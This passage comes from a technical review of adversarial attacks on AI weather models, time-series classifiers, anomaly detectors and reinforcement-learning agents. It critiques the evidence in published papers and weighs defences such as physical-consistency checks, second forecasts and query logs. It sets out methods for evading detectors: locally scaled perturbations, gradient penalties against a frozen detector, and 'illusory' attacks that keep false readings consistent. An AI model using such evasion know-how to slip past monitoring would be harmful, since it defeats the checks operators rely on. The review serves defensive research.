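Imgrund and colleagues also note that if the model were secret, the attacker would have to learn about it from its forecasts. At one query every 12 hours, 1,000 queries would take 500 days. The attacker could build a substitute model instead, but that would also take a long time.

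Weather centres also issue new forecasts continually, so an attacker has to keep up the deception until people act on it, which could help the defender. If the attacker adds the same noise to four successive states and the errors are independent, a pooled test would catch about 29% of the attacks, compared with 3.4% for a single state. But Imgrund and colleagues point out that past observations influence later states, so an attacker might achieve the same effect by spreading smaller changes over a longer period.

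### WAAPO: smooth changes to one variable

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines stealth by how the changes look on a map, without reference to measurement errors. Its white-box attack, WAAPO, targets FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts 20 weather variables. WAAPO can restrict the changes to one variable and one region. It also penalises extreme values and abrupt differences between neighbouring points, both in the input and in the resulting forecasts.

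The researchers tried to make the 24-hour forecast resemble the weather predicted for four days later. Changing only the temperature two metres above the ground worked nearly as well as changing all 20 variables. When they also restricted the changes to a region around South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target. They suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information from different regions.

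Arif and colleagues compare the size of the changes with random noise of 0.3 standard deviations in all 20 variables, which barely affects FourCastNet's forecasts. The changes in the single-variable attack were 0.565 times the overall size of this noise, and those in the regional attack were 0.105 times. They therefore describe the changes as smaller than random noise.

But these ratios average the changes over variables and places that the attack left alone. The single-variable attack changes only one of 20 variables, so the typical change in that variable is 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 standard deviations. A similar calculation gives about 0.59 standard deviations inside the region, which covers about 6% of the map. If the standard deviation is that of temperature across the globe, it is roughly 20 °C because the poles are much colder than the tropics, and the typical changes are about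 15 °C and 12 °C. These are hundreds of times the 0.028 °C in the GenCast example, and quality control would almost certainly find them.

Arif and colleagues did not test whether a person or a detector would notice the changes. Their evidence for the smoothness penalty is a pair of maps, one with a clearly visible patch and one where the changes blend in better. They also count it as a success that wind and pressure stayed the same while the temperature changed, but this is a clue to a defender that the data was altered, because those variables normally change together.

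Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) warn in *FABLE* that changing only one patch can leave a visible break at its edge. They measure stealth partly with Moran's I, which is high when nearby places have similar values, and partly by how each place's values relate over time. These measures cover some of what the chi-square test ignores.

Their own attack splits the data into local averages and local differences, and changes the differences more. For example, it might change rainfall of 10 and 12 mm at neighbouring points to 9.5 and 12.5 mm, which leaves the average at 11 mm. This keeps the overall map close to the original. But where neighbouring errors are strongly correlated, a test of differences between neighbours is well suited to finding such changes. Moran's I could miss them because it summarises the whole map in one number.

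### Physical links between variables

Imgrund and colleagues suggest looking for physical inconsistencies, since their attack doesn't enforce the laws that link weather variables. One such law links temperature to the height of pressure levels. Warming the air between the 1000 and 500 hPa levels by 1 °C makes that layer about 20 m thicker. If an attacker raised the layer's temperature in the data by 0.03 °C without changing the heights, the mismatch would be about 60 cm.

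Real data do not satisfy these laws exactly, so the check works only if ordinary mismatches are small enough. Imgrund and colleagues did not measure these mismatches. The check would be most useful against someone who altered the finished grid, because when the false data come from a satellite, assimilation tends to restore the links between variables. An attacker could also try to design changes that preserve these links. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast to generate physically plausible perturbations, though for a different purpose.

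Altered forecasts may also show inconsistencies. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) attacked GraphCast, another Google weather model, and could control the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones. But the forecasts had unrealistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential (a measure of pressure-level height), and the storms looked more blurred than usual. AI weather models often blur storms even without an attack, so a forecaster could not treat blurring alone as a sign of tampering.

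Checking forecasts against the local climate would catch cruder attacks. In Ho Chi Minh City, one of the places in the GenCast experiments, adding the average rise of 24.6 °C to a 30 °C afternoon would give nearly 55 °C, which no forecaster would accept.

### A second forecast and trusted data

A weather centre can also check an AI forecast against a traditional model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. Imgrund and colleagues consider running one whenever the AI predicts extreme weather, but reject this as insufficient. It would miss attacks that hide a storm, because the AI forecast would show no extreme weather to trigger the check. A disagreement between the two models wouldn't prove an attack either, since AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than traditional ones.

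The first objection no longer applies if the centre runs both the physical model and the AI model every time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has both kinds. The second objection sets too high a standard, because a check can be useful without proving an attack. If the physical model predicts that a hurricane will hit New Orleans and the AI model does not, forecasters have good reason to keep preparing for it while they investigate.

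A perturbation designed for GenCast may do little to a physical model, even if both models start from the same altered grid. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, argue that designing one for a physical model would take too much time and money to be feasible. They wrote this response, a white paper, for an EU programme that ECMWF helps to run. Two ECMWF employees reviewed it, but ECMWF does not vouch for its contents.

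Mahendran and colleagues take the GenCast attack seriously but call its ability to bypass monitoring "claimed". They note that nobody has observed such an attack on a working forecasting system and that an attacker would usually have to break into secured equipment first. They recommend monitoring the input data, comparing weather stations with each other and with earlier states, and using several AI models, so that an attacker has to fool most of them at once. They did not test these defences against the attack.

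One of their suggestions, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, would probably fail. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of two distributions. With 5 million independent values, a 0.08% rise in variance produces a gap of about 0.01 percentage points, but the gap must reach about 0.06 percentage points to raise an alarm at a 5% false alarm rate. Comparing stations is more promising because it uses location, and a station on the ground is independent of the satellite.

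Adversarial training is harder for weather than for images. Imgrund and colleagues expect it to require too much computation or to make forecasts less accurate. Mahendran and colleagues add that small differences in today's weather sometimes lead to very different weather later, so a model that learned to ignore them could miss real storms.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend that military and space operations use only trusted data sources. This would make forecasts less accurate, and an attacker might still compromise a trusted source. They also argue that weather services should delay the large-scale use of AI models until they can fully trust their data.

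A weather centre could limit its dependence on any one source without permanently dropping any. For its most important forecasts, the centre could repeat the assimilation without one operator's satellites and run the AI model again. The AI forecast takes less than ten minutes, but the assimilation takes much more computing. Leaving out a satellite with about 1% of the influence should usually change the forecast little. If a predicted hurricane disappears, or one appears that was not in the original forecast, forecasters know which data to examine first.

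## Detectors trained to recognise altered series

A trained detector learns from examples to recognise altered series, whereas the chi-square test that Imgrund and colleagues ran on weather data uses a fixed formula. The detector needs no physical model or second forecast, so it is easy to add to an existing system. Researchers have reported high accuracy for such detectors, but mostly against attackers who did not know about the detector.

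### Measuring roughness

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) proposed a detector for FGSM and BIM attacks. It uses two measures from chaos theory, both of which depend on the order of the readings.

The first, sample entropy, is low when a series keeps repeating its own patterns. It looks for pairs of short stretches that match, meaning that no reading differs by more than a tolerance, usually 0.2 standard deviations. It then checks how many pairs still match when each stretch gets one more reading:

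sample entropy = −ln(pairs that match with the extra reading ÷ pairs that match without it)

The result is about 0.08 if 92% of the pairs still match, and about 0.30 if 74% do. *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports these two values for one series before and after a BIM attack.

The other measure, detrended fluctuation analysis, subtracts the average from the series and keeps a running total of what remains. It cuts this total into windows, fits a straight line to each and calculates the total's typical distance from the lines. Comparing this distance between short and long windows shows whether deviations persist, a property called long-range correlation. Kim and colleagues use windows of only three to nine readings, so their version mostly measures local roughness.

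The 2020 detector draws a boundary around the measurements of unaltered series and flags anything outside it. Its accuracy reached 97% on the datasets where it performed best. *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) reports that the detector produced no usable measurements on 13 of the 85 datasets.

The 97% accuracy is also compatible with frequent false alarms. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar set the detector to assume that 10% of the training data are outliers. All of those data are unaltered, so the detector accepts false alarms on about 10% of unaltered series. If the rate is the same on new data, accuracy cannot exceed about 95% when half of the test series are altered. It can reach about 97% in their third test setting, where two-thirds are altered, but a detector that flags everything would score 67%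 there. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an operator who receives one unaltered series an hour would have two or three false alarms a day.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's detector replaces the two measures with a recurrence plot, a picture of how much each reading differs from every other. Perturbations appear in it as small blemishes. The method worked on all 85 datasets and was on average 3.65 times as fast. For multivariate data, they suggest measuring each channel separately and joining the results. That would miss changes visible only in the relationship between channels, such as opposite shifts in two thermometers that normally agree.

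The choice of detector can matter as much as the choice of measurements. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) combined statistical and chaos measures with features learned by a neural network to find attacks on multivariate engine data. With the same features, one standard detector had an F2 score of 89% and another 63%. F2 gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms. If half of the inputs were altered, flagging everything would score 83%, so even the 89% is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate.

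### An attack that keeps quiet stretches quiet

Kim and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiment on 55 single-channel datasets, with three types of classifier as targets. They trained their detectors on both altered and unaltered series. Alterations made by FGSM and BIM were easy to detect in smooth data, with 98% to 100% accuracy on OliveOil, a set of light spectra. But on ECG200, the heartbeats that Wang and colleagues showed to volunteers, accuracy was only 50% to 68%, and guessing would give 50%.

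They found that BIM gives itself away mainly in quiet stretches, because it allows the same change everywhere. Their attack, called TIA, adjusts the permitted change to the local variation:

permitted change = budget × (local standard deviation ÷ largest local standard deviation)

If load varies a tenth as much overnight as during the morning rise, a budget of 900 MW in the morning becomes 90 MW overnight. TIA penalises larger changes instead of forbidding them. It also changes only the stretches where the gradient is steepest. Either step alone achieved most of the improvement in evading the detector. For one classifier, the detector's accuracy fell from 81% under BIM to 69% with the local limit, 65% with the selected stretches and 64% with both.

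The table shows averages over all datasets. For the last three columns, Kim and colleagues trained the detector on FGSM, BIM and TIA together, then counted attacks that fooled the classifier and escaped the detector.

| Classifier | Accuracy on FGSM | Accuracy on BIM | Accuracy on TIA | FGSM success | BIM success | TIA success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 88% | 87% | 62% | 6% | 7% | 41% |
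| Convolutional | 87% | 81% | 64% | 6% | 16% | 53% |
| Recurrent | 85% | 78% | 61% | 6% | 15% | 44% |

Kim and colleagues call the accuracy a "detection rate", but it also depends on false alarms. An accuracy of 62% could mean that a detector catches 34% of altered series and wrongly flags 10% of unaltered ones.

The success rates suggest that the detector still missed many altered series after being retrained on examples of TIA, probably because the attack hardly changes the eight measurements on which the detector relies. A network that takes the whole series as input might do better, but Kim and colleagues did not test one. Their formula for the success rate differs from their description, because it divides by the number of altered series that pass the detector. If they used the formula, 53% is the share of undetected series that fool the classifier, and the share of all attacks that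 succeed is lower.

### Penalising an attack for being spotted

In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) let the attacker use the detector directly. Their detector is a neural network that takes a series and returns D, the probability that someone has altered it. They first train it on a strong attack that is easy to recognise. As long as its accuracy stays above 90%, they make the attack 20% weaker and retrain the detector so that it learns to spot smaller changes.

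The attack then repeats the FGSM step many times with an extra term:

change per step = ε · sign(gradient of [classifier's error − α · ln D])

Here ε is the size of one step. Since ln D becomes more negative as D falls, the second term favours changes that the detector classes as unaltered. A larger α puts more weight on hiding the change from the detector. Another version uses the harmonic mean of the two terms instead of their sum, so it needs no α.

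Sokerin and colleagues score the result with F1, the combination of recall and precision that Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also used:

- efficiency = 1 − F1 of the classifier on altered series
- concealability = 1 − F1 of the detector
- combined score = 2 × efficiency × concealability ÷ (efficiency + concealability)

The combined score, called successfulness, is low if either efficiency or concealability is low. An efficiency of 0.9 and a concealability of 0.1 give 0.18, while 0.5 for both gives 0.5. The tests covered six single-channel datasets and four types of classifier, for 24 combinations. The averages below include the attack with a smoothness penalty by Pialla and colleagues.

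| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| Detector penalty, sum | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |
| Detector penalty, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

The last column is the average of the scores from the 24 tests, so it differs from the result of applying the formula to the averages in the same row.

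The two penalised attacks have almost the same combined score because it gives efficiency and concealment equal weight. Efficiency is 0.117 lower than the plain attack's in the sum version, but only 0.042 lower in the harmonic version. The sum version is harder to detect, which matters more to an attacker whose victim checks the data often.

It also doesn't show how often an attack achieves both aims on the same series. If we simplify by treating the scores as percentages of series, 74% of the series altered by the sum version would fool the classifier and 88% would escape the detector, so between 62% and 74% would do both. For the harmonic version, the range would be 62% to 80%. Counting the series that do both, as Kim and colleagues say they did, would show which attack is more dangerous.

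### What the hidden attack hides from

A concealability of 0.878 corresponds to a detection rate of about 7% if half of the series are altered. Sokerin and colleagues report no false alarm rate, but if it was 10%, their detector flagged altered series less often than unaltered ones, so the attack made them look more normal than real data. In their example plots, the detector gives every disguised series a score below 0.2. A defender could check whether unaltered series also score that low and, if they rarely do, treat such scores as suspicious.

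The detector is an easy target because it never changes. Sokerin and colleagues train it on the plain attack, freeze it and let the attacker follow its gradient. A defender who found one disguised series could add it to the training data, and the attacker would have to start again. Sokerin and colleagues did not test a retrained detector, or one of a different type from the classifier under attack. They also did not apply the roughness measures to the disguised series, and Kim and colleagues did not test TIA against a similar detector. The failure of one frozen detector is therefore weak evidence about how well a defender's other tests would work.

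The size of the changes is another reason for caution. The main attack limits the size of each step but not the total change. Sokerin and colleagues usually run it for at least 40 steps of 0.005 to 0.05 units. Over 40 steps, a reading that moved in the same direction each time would change by 0.2 to 2 units. On standardised data, a change of 2 units is 20 times the limit that Kortmann and Cramer set by eye. A simple range check might catch such changes even if the network does not. Sokerin and colleagues say that the disguised series look more natural, but they support this only with plots of the first 50 or 100 readings.

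For each combination of dataset and classifier, they also tried several settings and reported the one with the best final score. They tried 24 settings for the sum version, but only four each for the plain attack and the harmonic version. A real attacker cannot choose settings this way without seeing how the detector classified the same series. The harmonic version's result is more convincing than the sum version's because it scored as well with far fewer attempts.

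The detector was also erratic, which the averages don't show. On the Coffee dataset, the plain attack already had a perfect combined score against one classifier, so the detector caught none of the altered series. On Strawberry, the plain attack scored no more than 0.12 against any of the four classifiers. The penalty is useful where the detector works, but part of the plain attack's average comes from cases where the detector failed even without the penalty.

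The method did badly with SimBA, the black-box attack that also damaged several foundation models. Sokerin and colleagues suspect that SimBA's random changes leave no pattern for the detector to learn. Without a good detector, the attacker has little guidance on how to hide the attack, but the defender is also unlikely to find it.

### Changing fewer values without seeing the model

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a black-box attack that has to get past a detector as well as fool the classifier. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary data rebuilds ordinary series well, so a large rebuilding error suggests tampering.

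Their attack alters at most 100 positions. To find the influential ones, it divides the series into four regions, changes each slightly and measures the effect on the output. It then subdivides the most sensitive regions until it reaches single positions. It estimates the gradient only at those positions, one value at a time, which takes far fewer queries than testing every value.

The table shows averages over five classifiers. For comparison, Ding and colleagues also altered the same number of positions chosen at random.

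| Dataset | Channels | Success | Detected | Success, random positions | Detected, random positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UWave | 3 | 57.5% | 14.3% | 27.5% | 49.8% |
| Climate | 1 | 70.3% | 21.0% | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| Eye | 14 | 93.8% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 53.5% |

On UWave, a set of hand gestures recorded by a motion sensor, the most successful earlier black-box attack fooled the classifiers 52.3% of the time, but the detector caught 91.8% of the series it altered. The new attack succeeded only slightly more often, but the detector caught far fewer of its series. Its clearest result was against a convolutional network, where it succeeded on all 88 test series and the detector caught only five of them.

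The results for recurrent networks are harder to interpret. Against one of them, the attack succeeded on 24 series and the detector flagged six. The reported detection rate of 6.8% appears to be six out of all 88 series, including those where the attack failed and may have changed very little. If all six flagged series were among the successful attacks, the detector caught a quarter of those. Ding and colleagues give no false alarm rate, so it is also unclear how strict the detector was.

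Their explanation of how the attack escapes detection overstates the benefit of changing fewer values. They report that a perturbation on UWave needs an L2 norm below 0.08 to escape the detector, and conclude that if all values change, each can change by less than 0.0001. They get this figure by dividing the norm by the 945 values in a series. But the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so the correct divisor is the square root of 945, and each value can change by about 0.0026. Concentrating the attack on one value in 50 raises this to about 0.018, a sevenfold gain rather than the fiftyfold gain they calculate.

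The detector caught about half of the attacks at random positions, so the number of altered values does not fully explain which attacks escape. Kim and colleagues' detector likewise flagged a series in which SparseFool, an attack that limits the number of changes but not their size, had altered only four values. Across five datasets, that detector's average accuracy was 89% for SparseFool, 92% for BIM and 62% for TIA. To escape detection, an attacker seems to need changes that are small and well placed as well as few.

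Additional channels did not obviously help the autoencoder. It caught about the same share of altered series on Eye, which has 14 channels, as on Climate, which has one. But the datasets differ in other ways, such as the number of categories. Eye has two and UWave has eight, which may explain why attacks on Eye succeeded more often.

In *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers of speech, brain signals, movement and driving. Their best attacks had success rates up to 51% higher than earlier black-box attacks and made changes up to 84% smaller. They note that several channels give a defender more correlations to analyse, but they judge stealth by the number and size of the changes.

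A black-box attack may also be detectable from its queries, even if the final series passes as ordinary. Shen and colleagues estimate a gradient by moving one value up and down and comparing the two outputs. A series as large as those in UWave would need 1,890 queries for one full gradient. Very small moves often produced no difference in the output, so the method starts with moves of up to 6 units. An operator who keeps a log of queries could look for long runs of nearly identical series with one value out of place.

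### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner's earlier work on images, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), tested ten detection methods against three kinds of attacker. The first is unaware of the detector, the second knows the method but not the trained detector, and the third knows everything. The third evaded all ten methods.

Two of the detectors were trained on altered images and caught at least 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at both the classifier and the detector, it succeeded every time, with changes only 10% to 13% larger. They found that detectors based on neural networks were the least effective, since a small change that can fool one network can usually be made to fool two.

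The most resistant method ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images whose label kept changing. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They then rewrote the attack's objective and succeeded 98% of the time. A detector may therefore withstand one informed attack only because that attack was weak.

An attacker who knows a detector's method can evade it without knowing its parameters. Against the same detector, an attacker who designed the changes on a separately trained copy succeeded 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were 15% larger. Keeping a detector's parameters secret may therefore not protect it for long.

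Theory also gives a reason to doubt strong claims. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector reliable up to some distance can be turned into a classifier reliable up to half that distance. Suppose a heartbeat detector is reliable up to 0.2, meaning that it accepts and correctly labels the original, and either flags or correctly labels every version within 0.2 of it. An attacker changes a heartbeat by 0.1. If the detector flags the altered heartbeat, the defender searches within 0.1 of it for a version that the detector accepts. The search will succeed because the original is one such version. Any version it finds is within 0.2 of the original, so the detector labels it correctly.

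The search would take far too long for this to be a usable defence, but it provides a check on published results. Tramèr applied it to 14 image detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The proof works for any measure of distance, so it also covers time series classifiers. However, it compares systems with the same information, so it does not limit what a defender can gain from a sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

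Work on time series has only partly followed this lesson. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar assume an attacker who is unaware of their detector, and leave informed attackers to future work. Kim and colleagues designed TIA around the weaknesses of a known detector, and Sokerin and colleagues used the detector's gradient, which is closer to what Carlini and Wagner recommend. But both papers study attacks, and the defender gets at most one chance to retrain. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) studies defence for images, and trains detectors on attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. It notes that most evaluations still assume the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

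Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, which for hourly inputs is about one false alarm every four days. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Sokerin and colleagues does this. The false alarm rate can depend heavily on the dataset. *ReLATE+* (2025) checks multivariate series for attacks in two ways, by overall frequencies and by local variations. On one dataset, the frequency method flagged much of the unaltered data, while the local method flagged none of it.

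### When the detector is the target

Many plants and satellites already use trained detectors to find faults, and an attacker can target these detectors directly. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, applied FGSM and PGD to detectors for multivariate data from spacecraft and computer servers. These detectors typically compare readings with a prediction, as residual alarms in control systems do. The attack budget was 0.1 standard deviations. They justify it by the scaling of the data, not by a test of what anyone would notice.

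Detector performance, measured by precision, recall and F1, fell to as low as 0%. These measures reach zero only when a detector catches no real anomalies. An attacker could use this to hide a fault or the effects of another attack.

An attacker may instead try to cause false alarms. Small changes to data from a Korean satellite made a detector used by the country's space agency flag the entire stretch of readings. This attack is conspicuous, but because only about 1% of the readings in that dataset are real anomalies, operators may conclude that the detector is broken and switch it off. They could guard against this by first checking the raw readings with a simpler rule.

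## Software agents acting on altered observations

A software agent receives readings such as position and speed, chooses an action, and then receives new readings that depend partly on that action. To escape notice, an attacker who alters the readings must keep them consistent with each other and with the agent's actions. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022; final version at ICLR 2024) showed that common attacks on agents fail to do this and introduced attacks that do it much better.

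One test system is CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. Every 0.02 seconds, the agent reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, then pushes the cart left or right. It earns one point per step until the pole tips too far, the cart leaves the track, or the score reaches 500.

### Readings that contradict each other

Suppose a cart rolls at a steady 1 m/s, and an attacker may change each position reading by up to 0.05 m but leaves the speed reading alone.

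| Time | 0.00 s | 0.02 s | 0.04 s | 0.06 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real position | 0.00 m | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0.06 m |
| Reported position | 0.05 m | −0.03 m | 0.09 m | 0.01 m |
| Reported speed | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Speed implied by reported positions | | −4 m/s | 6 m/s | −4 m/s |

Every reading is within the budget, yet the cart seems to jump back and forth while its reported speed stays the same. Small changes can also make the readings inconsistent with the agent's actions. In CartPole, a push to the right normally raises the cart's speed by about 0.2 m/s in one step. If the attacker adds 0.15 m/s to the reading before the push and subtracts 0.15 m/s from the reading after it, the reported speed falls by 0.1 m/s.

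Consistent false readings can quickly exceed a small budget. If the attacker reports a speed of 1.05 m/s, the reported position has to move away from the real one by 1 mm per step to match. The gap reaches the limit of 0.05 m after 50 steps, or one second.

### Perfect and ε-illusory attacks

A perfect illusory attack changes the readings without changing how likely the agent is to see any particular sequence of readings and actions. The KL divergence between the altered and unaltered streams is therefore zero, and no test of those streams can detect the attack better than guessing.

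Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time. The agent sees the state and chooses one of two actions. An attacker who always reports the wrong state does the most harm, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time, which a defender could notice after a little over 20 runs. The perfect attack always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The agent still sees A in a third of runs, although two-thirds of the reports are false. The perfect attack lowers the agent's average reward from 1 to 1/6, while the detectable attack lowers it to 0.

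In CartPole, the attacker starts by reporting the mirror image of the real state. If the pole leans slightly left, the agent sees it leaning right. The attacker then simulates a cart from that mirrored state, applies each of the agent's pushes to it and reports the result to the agent. The agent sees itself balancing a pole while the real one falls over. A replayed recording would be easier to detect, because it would not respond to the agent's pushes.

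The attack depends on the defender not knowing the exact starting state. CartPole begins in a random state near the centre, and mirror-image states are equally likely. If the defender knew the starting state and the physics had no randomness, only the true readings would fit. Franzmeyer and colleagues also prove that some systems allow no perfect attack. For example, an agent that can succeed with a fixed series of actions can ignore the readings.

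An ε-illusory attack maximizes harm while keeping the divergence over a whole run at or below ε. A separate budget, B, limits the size of the changes.

The attacker trains a network to produce the false readings, rewarding it when the agent does badly and penalising it when a reading differs from what would physically follow from the previous reported reading and the agent's action. The penalty grows if the average squared difference over 50 steps exceeds a limit. The attacker uses this average in place of the divergence, which is very hard to calculate for long sequences. Franzmeyer and colleagues controlled the divergence only in the one-step example, so their larger tests don't establish that the attacks meet the formal definition.

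### What stealth cost the attacker

The test environments for the attacks were CartPole, a pendulum the agent must hold upright, and two simulated running robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The budget B was 0.05 or 0.2 on readings scaled by their largest absolute value, so B = 0.2 allows a single reading to be wrong by a fifth of that value. The perfect attack has no such limit and may replace the readings entirely.

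The detector learns how the unaltered system behaves, scores how unusual each step is and adds up the evidence over time. Its threshold gives false alarms in about 3% of runs. For comparison, the table includes SA-MDP, an attack that trains a network only to reduce the agent's reward. Each cell gives the average reward with B = 0.2, followed by the share of runs the detector flagged.

| System | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
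| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

In CartPole, the ε-illusory attack did more than 99% as much damage as SA-MDP, so staying hidden barely reduced the attack's effect. An upright pole falls by itself, so a few wrong pushes are enough to topple it. The CartPole result is also what one would expect from Khazraei and colleagues' result for unstable plants. In the other three systems, the ε-illusory attack did between 66% and 71% as much damage as SA-MDP.

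The perfect attack's damage ranged from 96% of SA-MDP's in CartPole to 16% in Hopper. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that Hopper's foot moves in much the same way whatever the agent sees. On the pendulum, the perfect attack has zero divergence but did more damage than the ε-illusory attack, probably because only the ε-illusory attack had to stay within the size budget.

Making the changes consistent hid attacks much better than making them smaller did. With B = 0.05, the detector still flagged 76% to 100% of SA-MDP runs but at most 1.5% of ε-illusory runs.

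These low rates are less impressive than they look, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to this detector's sensitivity in each system. The training penalty and the detector also both measure roughly how far each reading departs from a prediction based on the previous step. A test for links between distant steps might catch more. An earlier version of the study used a simpler detector, which also checked only one step at a time and flagged 1.6% to 6.2% of runs under a similar attack.

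In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the ε-illusory runs but 3.1% of the unaltered ones. With 1,000 runs of each kind, that would be 0 versus 31, a difference too large to be chance. The altered streams therefore looked more regular to the detector than real ones, as did some of Sokerin and colleagues' disguised series, so a defender could also flag unusually low scores.

The detection rates also don't show whether the alarm came in time. Under SA-MDP, the CartPole agent lasted about nine steps, or less than 0.2 seconds. Franzmeyer and colleagues count every flagged run as harmless in some of the damage scores they report, which assumes the alarm always comes before the harm.

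### Ten participants and 42 videos

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people notice the attacks. The ten participants were graduate-level students who didn't know the purpose of the study. Each first watched an introductory video of each unaltered system, then 18 pendulum videos of 100 frames and 24 CartPole videos of 10 frames, in random order within each group. Each combination of system and condition in the table had six videos, all with B = 0.2. MNP, another ordinary attack, works only on CartPole because it needs a fixed set of actions to choose from.

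For each video, the participants said whether the system was the same as in the introduction. The table shows how often they said it was not.

| Condition | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| ε-illusory | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| MNP | not applicable | 83.3% | not applicable |

The participants clearly noticed the ordinary attacks, but flagged the ε-illusory videos about as often as the unaltered ones. Unlike most studies of stealth, this one reports a false alarm rate, which is high. The CartPole clips may have been too short to judge, since ten frames cover only 0.2 seconds of simulated time.

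The percentages fit nine people better than ten. With six videos per condition, nine people give 54 answers, and 17 of 54 is 31.5%, which is impossible with 60 answers. Each margin of error is also a third of its percentage, which suggests that the researchers divided the percentage by the square root of nine instead of calculating the uncertainty.

Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that the participants could not distinguish ε-illusory videos from unaltered ones, but the study is too small to rule out a modest ability to do so. If there were 54 answers per cell and all were independent, the real detection rate for these videos could be up to about 11 percentage points above the false alarm rate. The uncertainty is larger than this because each person gave many answers. The participants' results are also identical in the earlier version of the paper, so they probably watched a slightly different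 attack from the one in the final detector tests.

A larger study of attacks on lane detection, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), had 60 participants watch simulated driving videos. The participants believed the study was about weather conditions, and the researchers excluded anyone who already knew its real purpose.

### From a few readings to camera images

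The largest system in the illusory attack experiments has 17 readings, while a small camera image has thousands of pixels. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks don't scale to images. They instead train an image generator on recordings of the unaltered environment and steer it towards pictures that lead the agent to act badly.

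One version of the attack stays close to the real scene but might remove a pedestrian from a crossing. The other creates a consistent but false sequence in which, for example, the car has already passed the crossing. In the video game Freeway, an undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. Against an agent with a strong defence, the false sequence reduced the score to 10.6, and the version close to reality reduced it to 21.8. Under PGD, which changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the defended agent scored 30.0.

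Sun and colleagues report that an autoencoder rebuilt their false images with less than a third of the error it had on PGD images. But the attack uses this autoencoder to make its images more realistic, so the comparison favours the attack. The researchers measure consistency over time by how much successive images differ, which doesn't show whether the change fits the agent's last action. The generator doesn't use that action when producing the next image, so the false sequence may contradict it. If the agent brakes and the next image shows the car speeding up, comparing the images with the brake command could expose the attack.

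Two studies from 2026 include related tests, but neither repeats the original one. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied an "Illusory" attack to agents that take images as input, reducing rewards by 16.5% in a walking task and 23.8% in the game Pong. They treat it as an attack that alters each frame separately, which leaves out much of the consistency that defines an illusory attack, and their main results include no detector. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two detectors but runs them on 1,000 individual states, so they can't detect changes between states, such as a sudden jump in a cart's position.

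### A reading the attacker cannot reach

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried to make the agent itself more robust with randomized smoothing and adversarial training, but neither helped much against large changes. Against the ordinary attacks, smoothing improved the agent's performance by an average of 61% with B = 0.05 but 15% with B = 0.2. Adversarial training improved it by 10% with B = 0.05 and 8% with B = 0.2.

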